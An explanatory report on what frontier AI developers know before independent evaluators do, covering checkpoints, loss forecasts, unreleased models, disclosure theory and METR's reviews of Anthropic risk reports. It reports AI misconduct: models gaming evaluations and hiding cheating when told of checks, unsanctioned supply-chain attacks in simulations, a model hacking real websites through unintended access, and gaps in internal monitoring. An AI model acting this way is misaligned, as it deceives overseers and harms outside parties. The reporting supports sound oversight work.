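# Information asymmetry between frontier AI developers and independent evaluators about upcoming capabilities

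## Who tests frontier AI models, and what they cannot see

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Independent evaluators are nonprofits, firms and government bodies outside these companies that test the models or check the companies' claims about model safety. They typically examine whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a computer network without human guidance.

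The developer has the model before outside evaluators do, knows how it made the model, and knows what it plans to train next. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a dealing has relevant information that the other lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and products that anyone can use. A developer that gives evaluators more access usually does so under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

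### From training run to release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. In initial training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until it predicts the data well. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work and trains it to behave in certain ways, such as declining dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from what developers do after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

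During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each is a working model that staff can question, test, or return to if later training goes wrong. The company releases the final checkpoint. An outsider who tests an earlier checkpoint is testing a different model from the released model, and how much the two differ depends on the training in between.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, whether to write code, run experiments or test for safety. It lasts weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues to the reports that new laws require. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to cover internal deployment because a company may never release a model, and the model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

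Developers also measure their models against a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. A capability threshold is a level at which the policy requires further safeguards or assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such frameworks and finds capability thresholds in nine. In the versions it compares, Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI required safeguards before release for models at its "High" threshold, and during development for models at its "Critical" threshold, regardless of release plans.

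Outsiders have usually started testing a model shortly before its release or some time after it. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was already doing some of this in 2024, but AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described a better arrangement, in which evaluators would test at intervals throughout a model's life, including the point during training when it surpasses the best existing system. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, lists fifteen reports on particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the companies concerned. The three without company involvement covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

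### The main evaluators

METR is concerned with whether developers are on track to lose control of their own systems. It became known for measuring what AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain those actions.

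Apollo Research studies a narrower part of the same problem, which it calls scheming: an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its makers did not want. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's public release in 2024. According to its *About Apollo*, it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, in 2026. It is now also building a tool for monitoring AI agents.

SecureBio, which covers biology, writes question sets on laboratory work, gives agents tasks such as designing DNA fragments, and has experienced virologists and microbiologists talk to the models for hours. Developers run some of its tests themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, studies what developers publish. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*, it sorted the biology tests in model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model.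 Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was among the three most common.

AISI has the wider remit of the two government bodies. It is part of the UK's science ministry and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It studies the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and AI systems' ability to evade human control and influence people's views. AISI says that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". It had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025.

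The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recently changed its name to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of its published work carries the older abbreviation. It works through voluntary agreements with companies and focuses on national security: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of foreign systems. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

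### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

These bodies variously test capabilities, propensities and safeguards. A capability is something a model can do when a tester draws out its best performance. A propensity is something the model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as cheat on a task. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks answers about pathogens.

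From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. It refused none of them, so the score is a fairly clean measure of its capability. It also outscored every human expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only a subset of the questions.

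Other tests in the same week gave less clear results. On a task that asked for DNA fragments that would evade the screening of genetic orders, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts, though even when it refused, it typically gave a partly correct answer. It refused a set of protein-design tasks so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its skill. A trained refusal is both a safeguard and a propensity, and it hides the underlying capability. SecureBio therefore asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, so it can learn what a model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

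Propensities need a different kind of test, because the tester must leave the model a choice. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software or services on which other systems depend. A hacking test can measure a model's capability to mount one, but its score would not have revealed GPT-6 Astra's propensity to do so without authorisation.

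Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Apollo Research wrote in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was dropping in frontier models, which could mean that the models were becoming aligned or that they were getting better at whatever they predicted their grader would reward. Its study, summarised in its *Scheming research*, found that such reward-seeking was increased by the reinforcement learning in production training, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Safety frameworks, meanwhile, focus mostly on capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage that METR reproduces, tells companies to define their risk levels in terms of capabilities and lets them choose whether to add propensities,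 meaning how a model tends to behave.

### Three kinds of hidden knowledge

The asymmetry between developers and evaluators has three parts, and an outsider could close one of them while the others stayed open.

Facts about a model that exists include its test scores, its failures in internal use and how it behaves without safeguards. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. During that time, the public had no means of checking abilities the model already had.

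A developer chooses how much computing power to use for its next training run, and can forecast the result before the run begins using scaling laws, the observed relationship between computing power in training and performance. In its first year, AISI used the same relationship to guess which systems would match or surpass the best of the day, and admitted that the method could miss risky ones. The developer's forecast can also be wrong, but the developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, which outsiders have to estimate unless the company tells them.

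Developers use AI to do AI research, and nobody can determine how much faster this makes their models improve by testing a single model, however thoroughly. Outsiders can measure the pace of improvement across the models they receive. AISI, for example, found that the length of the tasks that models complete unaided in its narrow set of cyber tests was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Such measurements don't show the pace inside a company. METR counts that pace among the key questions on which the public needs more evidence, and in October 2026 it independently assessed the pace at Anthropic.

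### Why the test must come before the capability

A test result can affect a decision only if it arrives before the decision. For example, the deadline under one of OpenAI's two thresholds is the release date, while under the other it falls during development. Timely results can change what a company does. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

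Running the tests already takes much of the available time. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and trials that compare people working with and without the model can each take several weeks. AISI called these tiers a work in progress, and the figures mostly cover running existing tests, with little time included for developing new ones.

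To invent a test, evaluators have to choose a path to harm, work out which abilities a person or a model would need along it, and write tasks that require those abilities. Someone then has to collect baselines, because a regulator could not interpret a score of 52.0% on a virology test if human virologists and older models had not taken the same test. If SecureBio had started writing its questions on 2 April, it would have had no finding to report on 9 April.

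AISI says it aims to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and define in advance which results exceed it, to avoid disputes over what a score means once a model is finished. The EU's Code similarly requires companies to include at least one risk level that their model has not yet reached. Someone therefore has to describe an ability that the current model lacks and find a way to measure it. A developer can do this with partial knowledge of its next model, while an outside evaluator often has only the latest public model to go by. Waiting for firmer evidence also carries risks, but acting on too little can entrench measures that do not work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

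A test written early has more time to leak, and a model that has trained on the questions will score well without having the ability being tested. So evaluators also keep some information secret. SecureBio shares some tasks with no one outside the organization, and does not give companies the solutions to the private tests it runs for them. Because its work is sensitive, AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods or research objectives.

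## What developers know before anyone else

A developer works out the scaling laws for its next model by training a series of much smaller models with the same methods and measuring how quickly error falls as computing power grows.

Researchers call this error the loss, or log-perplexity. During initial training, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Across a series of runs, the loss tends to follow a curve of this form:

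L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used for training, and researchers fit a, b and L₀ to completed runs. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much computing power they added. They then extend the curve to a larger C to forecast the loss.

Developers can forecast a model's performance very accurately. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast the model's success rate on part of a programming test. But GPT-4 reversed the pattern on another task, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

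Inferring a model's abilities from its loss is much harder. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal losses and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 lowers that to 2.1, but nothing in this drop indicates a gain in mathematics in particular.

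Capabilities can also grow while the loss barely changes. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. An evaluator can learn from this forecast roughly when to expect new capabilities, but not which tasks to write to test for them.

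### Computing power and unpublished methods

The curve holds only while the training methods stay the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old pace.

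This result calls for caution because the losses are for text from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company admits that the sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

If the acceleration is real, better methods probably explain much of it. Pachocki writes of an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in initial training and thinks another could come as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who believes that using computing power more efficiently, rather than using more of it, is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A developer that has found a better method knows that its old curve no longer applies, but outsiders who know only how much computing power it has will forecast too little progress.

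Knowing the training method doesn't tell a developer how a model will behave, so the developer still has to test it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the risk report the company published in August 2026, describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase rewards. The model then cheated for reward in settings outside its training, and when testers told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the attempts. It still looked well behaved when no reward or grader was in view. Mowshowitz had expected the bad behaviour to spread further.

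Developers also know about mistakes they made in training. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that some of its training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. An evaluator can't tell from the reasoning alone whether a model was trained this way.

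### Checkpoints

Once training is under way, staff can test checkpoints. These tests are their most direct evidence of what the finished model will be able to do, but they tend to understate its abilities because later training adds more. Epoch AI traced a public disagreement about Claude Mythos Preview to this difference between early and later versions. Some published comparisons used an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber skills. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much stronger.

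AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint had outperformed the earlier one. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the newer checkpoint completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A low score on an early checkpoint therefore supports only a weak claim about the model that follows it, though a high score is much harder to dismiss.

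Developers' own decisions have the same weakness. Anthropic now reviews a model before letting staff use it widely. Mowshowitz reports that this review is short, consists mostly of discussion among the people responsible, and takes most or all of its evidence from older checkpoints. He accepts that a better review would be expensive, but expects it to become harder to refuse.

### Internal use and incident logs

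Developers learn from internal use how well a model handles long, poorly specified work. In September 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its own research agents. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning. Such figures give a fair idea of what AI-assisted research inside the company will look like over the next few months.

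Asking staff for their impressions works less well. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

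Staff also learn most about how well the model does their own work, which is largely programming and AI research. Few of them try to culture viruses, so even after months of heavy use they have little idea how much the model would help someone who does.

Incident logs should fill part of this gap, but only if someone reads them. Anthropic uses older Claude models to monitor internal traffic. According to Mowshowitz, one of these monitors covers 25% of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools, while much other traffic is sampled at 0.2% or less. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff then read around 50 records a week.

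Under these arrangements, Anthropic failed for months to notice two large problems that its own records would have revealed. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 occasions when a model under evaluation had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, including three when it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure from the same risk report, in which filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

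### How long is the private lead?

The private lead is the time by which a developer's best internal model is ahead of the best public model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI was already holding back a model with gold-medal performance at the top international mathematics competition.

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic used it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026, so internal use must have begun by about 24 February. The public learned of the model through an accidental data leak, which Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. Early customers were already trying the model by then. METR may have seen it sooner, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal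 models between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* after the announcement.

Anthropic may never release Model 2, which it disclosed in its August risk report. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions without intending to release them, and that Model 2 is one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic staff still used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

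Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, it was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz converts into about a month of progress. Its lead was much larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The comparison with Mythos Preview is slightly unfair because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is the better measure. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic never gave Model 2 a broad set of general skills, so the index understates it. If he is right, an outsider with access to the model and standard benchmarks would still have missed its main advantage.

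In October 2026, OpenAI revealed an unreleased model by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups of related results. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Researchers objected to the model being closed (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Although mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model, they can't give it their own problems, and evaluators can't test whether it will break into a network.

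*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, cites more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the size of the gap. But the sources are anonymous, and they gave no scores, so "far more powerful" could mean one release ahead or several.

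| Model | In internal use by | Outside access | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 24 February 2026 (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Early customers by 26 March (Nolan); possibly METR before 16 March (METR) | Announced 7 April, for selected organisations only (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026 (Mowshowitz) | Not reported in August, when Anthropic disclosed the model | None planned as of August (Axios) |
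| OpenAI's mathematics model | Early October 2026 (Constantin) | Finished manuscripts only | Still unreleased on 24 November (Mills) |

For Mythos Preview, these dates give a lead of about a month over the first known customers and six weeks over the announcement. The lead over the general public was longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, but its *System Card* (2026) states that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. By 11 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, which Epoch AI places in the Mythos family. If Fable 5 is the fair comparison, the lead over the public was about three and a half months. For the other two models, the lead had no end date.

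### When developers are surprised

Having a model before anyone else helps a developer anticipate capabilities only if it understands the model, and in 2026 developers were often unsure about models they had already trained. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. It also retroactively raised its February rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

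Mythos Preview is the best example of a capability jump that trend lines did not predict. By Mowshowitz's reading of the risk report, Anthropic's Opus models had stayed close to the trend on the company's own capability index, while Mythos came out several months ahead of it. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing working exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic may have anticipated some of this from its training loss, but it has not published comparable figures.

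Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs at both companies had shocked researchers. This is hearsay, and a researcher on one team can be shocked by something a colleague on another predicted. But it fits Pachocki's description of the technology as something developers grow more than they design. On this evidence, developers have a large advantage in knowing the timing and general strength of the next model, but a much smaller one in knowing its particular dangerous abilities until someone at the company tests for them.

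### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders can extrapolate the trend in public models, but they see each model late. Suppose the best public model at any time matches what the developer had internally d months earlier. If d stays constant, outsiders measure the pace of progress correctly but are d months behind. If d grows by one month every four months, they measure only three quarters of the true pace. A model that the developer never releases, such as Model 2, doesn't appear in the trend.

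Chip purchases give a rough ceiling on a company's computing power, but they don't show how the company divides it between customers, experiments and the next training run, or how efficiently it trains models. Hiring is even weaker evidence. A job advertisement for virologists suggests that a company is starting or expanding work in biology, but it appears long before the new staff produce anything, and existing staff can move to a new subject without any public sign.

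The best evidence that developers know first comes from the developers themselves. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's loss figures as rare information from a closed company, and said they settled whether pre-training had stopped producing gains. The chart of these figures mostly places models at their release dates, and it turns sharply downwards in February 2026. OpenAI's staff must therefore have seen the improvement before then, while everyone else had to wait until 22 November.

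## What developers publish about coming capabilities, and what they hold back

OpenAI chose to publish its training losses, and Anthropic to describe Model 2 in a public report. Neither choice was obviously in the company's interest, because each drew attention to abilities that the public could not check. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why companies volunteer information that might count against them and when they withhold it.

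In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who knows the quality of its goods may reveal it even if no law requires disclosure. Buyers expect a seller with good news to announce it, so they read silence as bad news.

Suppose each developer has private evidence about the risk from its next model, with a score from 0 (alarming) to 100 (reassuring), and outsiders consider every score equally likely. Each developer wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible, and can withhold its score but not falsify it. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average score, 50, so any developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that the silent developers had scores between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Developers with scores above 25 would now publish, which would lower the assumed score to 12.5, and so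 on. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with every developer publishing, except perhaps one with a score of 0, which has nothing to gain or lose.

If AI companies behaved like this, independent evaluators would hardly need access to unreleased models, because they could ask a question and assume the worst of any company that declined to answer.

### Why some developers stay silent

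Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive. Robert Verrecchia worked out this case in 1983, with the value of the information to competitors as the main example of a cost. Suppose that disclosure costs a developer 20 points on the same scale. A developer with a score of t ends up with t − 20 if it publishes. If everyone below t stays silent, outsiders assume that a silent developer has t/2. The developer at the dividing line does equally well either way:

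t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Developers below 40 therefore stay silent, and outsiders assume that each of them has 20. A developer with 35 would get 15 by publishing and 20 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, although its evidence is only slightly worse than average. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer with 2. If publishing took away 50 points, no developer would publish.

Silence also survives if outsiders don't know whether the developer has any evidence. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed this case, in which disclosure is free but there is a chance q that the company has nothing to disclose. Outsiders who meet with silence have to average over two possibilities. A developer without evidence has an expected score of 50, and a developer that is hiding a score below t has an expected score of t/2. At the dividing line, t equals this average:

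t = [50q + (1 − q)·(t/100)·(t/2)] / [q + (1 − q)·(t/100)]

Developers stay silent if their scores are below t = 100·√q/(1 + √q), where q is the share of developers with no evidence. If q is 0.2, the threshold is 31 and about 45% of all developers say nothing. Slightly more than half of these are hiding bad results. The rest have no evidence, and outsiders underrate them by assuming a score of 31 instead of the 50 they would assume if they knew that no evidence existed.

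Dye treated q, the probability of having no result to disclose, as fixed, but an AI developer decides how much to test. Private testing helps its reputation as long as it can withhold bad results. If q is 0.2, outsiders credit a developer that tests its model and publishes only scores above 31 with about 55 points on average, compared with 31 for a developer that never tests.

The incentive changes when results are hard to hide. If a company has to publish whatever it finds, outsiders will believe it when it says it has no evidence, and will assume the average result, 50. Running the test also yields 50 on average, so the company pays for the test and gains nothing. A bad result may also oblige it to delay a release or build expensive safeguards. A company that already expects a bad result therefore does best not to test, or to test only where it expects to find little, so that it can truthfully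 say it has seen no evidence of danger.

A safety framework can weaken this incentive by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out. A developer that hasn't tested for the capability would then have to apply the safeguards.

The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good and which are bad. Evidence that a model can break into well-defended networks alarms a regulator but may impress a customer or an investor, so a company can have reasons to advertise it. The theory also works only for evidence that outsiders can verify. They may discount a chief executive's claim that progress is fast.

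### Good reasons for secrecy

A detailed account of how a model designed a pathogen or broke into a network could help someone do the same. Details of a company's monitoring could help an intruder or a misbehaving model evade it. Developers can often deal with both problems by publishing a result without the method, much as SecureBio publishes test scores but keeps the questions private.

Sharing the method in confidence also carries some risk, because attackers target evaluators too. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

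Information that would help rivals go faster is harder to handle. A training method that speeds up one company's research would probably speed up another's, so a company that worries about the pace of AI has a safety reason to keep it secret as well as a commercial one. An outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell which motive led to it. Publishing the result without the method doesn't help much here. The best evidence of whether AI is speeding up research is internal measurements of what has improved and by how much, and competitors may learn from those measurements where to look for similar improvements.

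### What the safety frameworks promise

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". But its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, so OpenAI may have to act on a test result months before the promise requires it to publish that result. The promise doesn't cover models that OpenAI never releases.

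In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document leaves the older framework in force as the company's own approach, including where that approach goes further than the law.

Anthropic ties publication to dates and covers models it has not released. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, it publishes risk reports, which are its arguments about how much risk its models pose at a given date. Each report covers what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what protections are in place. Anthropic may redact sensitive details about its training methods or the organisations it works with. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it treats unreleased models, and it assesses Model 2 alongside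 Mythos 5.

The policy also commits Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap sets out planned work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic treats as public goals rather than hard commitments. It contains little for an evaluator who wants to know what the next model will do. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an outsider who wanted to build those evaluations in advance would have to guess.

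The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commit the company to regularly testing whether its models are approaching capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". The company aims to inform the relevant government authorities if a model has reached such a level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so this notice would come only after the model had the capability.

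OpenAI and Google DeepMind could keep these promises without saying when they expect to cross a threshold. Anthropic's wording of its threshold for automated research comes closer to promising a forecast. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research could plausibly account for much of that doubling.

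Anthropic defines the doubling as making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If better methods and more computing power together had the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubled progress would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) each year. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double progress, since they also depend on computing power to test their ideas.

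Because the definition includes what Anthropic expects, the company could cross the threshold based on an internal forecast. But Anthropic makes both the forecast and the decision, and outsiders would need a lot of private data to dispute either.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI went further than its framework promised. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, announced that Astra, a model OpenAI had not released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in programming and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out. It had issued a similar notice about biology in June 2025.

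A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models no higher than "High", one level below.

Evaluators learned from the notice which danger had grown and roughly by how much. Anyone with a set of hacking tasks could infer that tasks on poorly defended systems would no longer be hard enough. Evaluators did not learn which tests Astra had passed, what it had scored, or when OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, so a few evaluators could expect to learn more.

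OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Outsiders rarely hear about such steps while a company is taking them.

OpenAI published its notice even though, in the simple theory, a company with alarming evidence keeps it to itself. It said the public and the security community should know about a possible shift in capabilities. It also had other reasons to publish: it could tell potential customers that a very strong model was coming, and it could tell readers that Astra had played no part in an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents had exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After that incident, people would probably have read silence about a stronger model as bad news, which is the pressure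 that Grossman and Milgrom described.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Finding out what a published report leaves out requires comparing it with the private version. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025, when the company published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that its models might act to sabotage human aims. The report describes the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own policy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions.

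Four more reviews followed in 2026.

| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| 8 May | Automated research, February report | Very low | Agreed |
| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | Low | Agreed, as a best guess |
| 5 November | Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed, but thought an early warning threshold might have been crossed |

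METR accepted the rating every time but was much less satisfied with the arguments, most clearly in its May review. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It had significant objections to the reasoning and to how Anthropic presented its evidence. For instance, Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research but had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

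METR also found that Anthropic, in summarising a survey of its staff, had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error mattered more because the sample was small, which METR had already criticised. Readers of the public summary could not have found the mistake because they couldn't see the individual answers. The theory of disclosure assumes that a company can't misstate its evidence, but here a company did, probably by accident.

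METR agreed with the rating anyway because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself after Anthropic released it, and because nobody had publicly reported since the release that the model had automated research in any important field. METR argued similarly in the March review, saying it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability becoming known.

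That kind of reassurance isn't available for a model the public can't use. If Anthropic had submitted the same two reports before releasing Opus 4.6, METR would have had to rely much more on evidence it considered weak. Reports on upcoming capabilities always have this problem, as did the August report where it covered Model 2.

#### The October review

Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

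Anthropic could veto the review and had a redaction right, which is a developer's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. It used neither. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, but kept all its conclusions.

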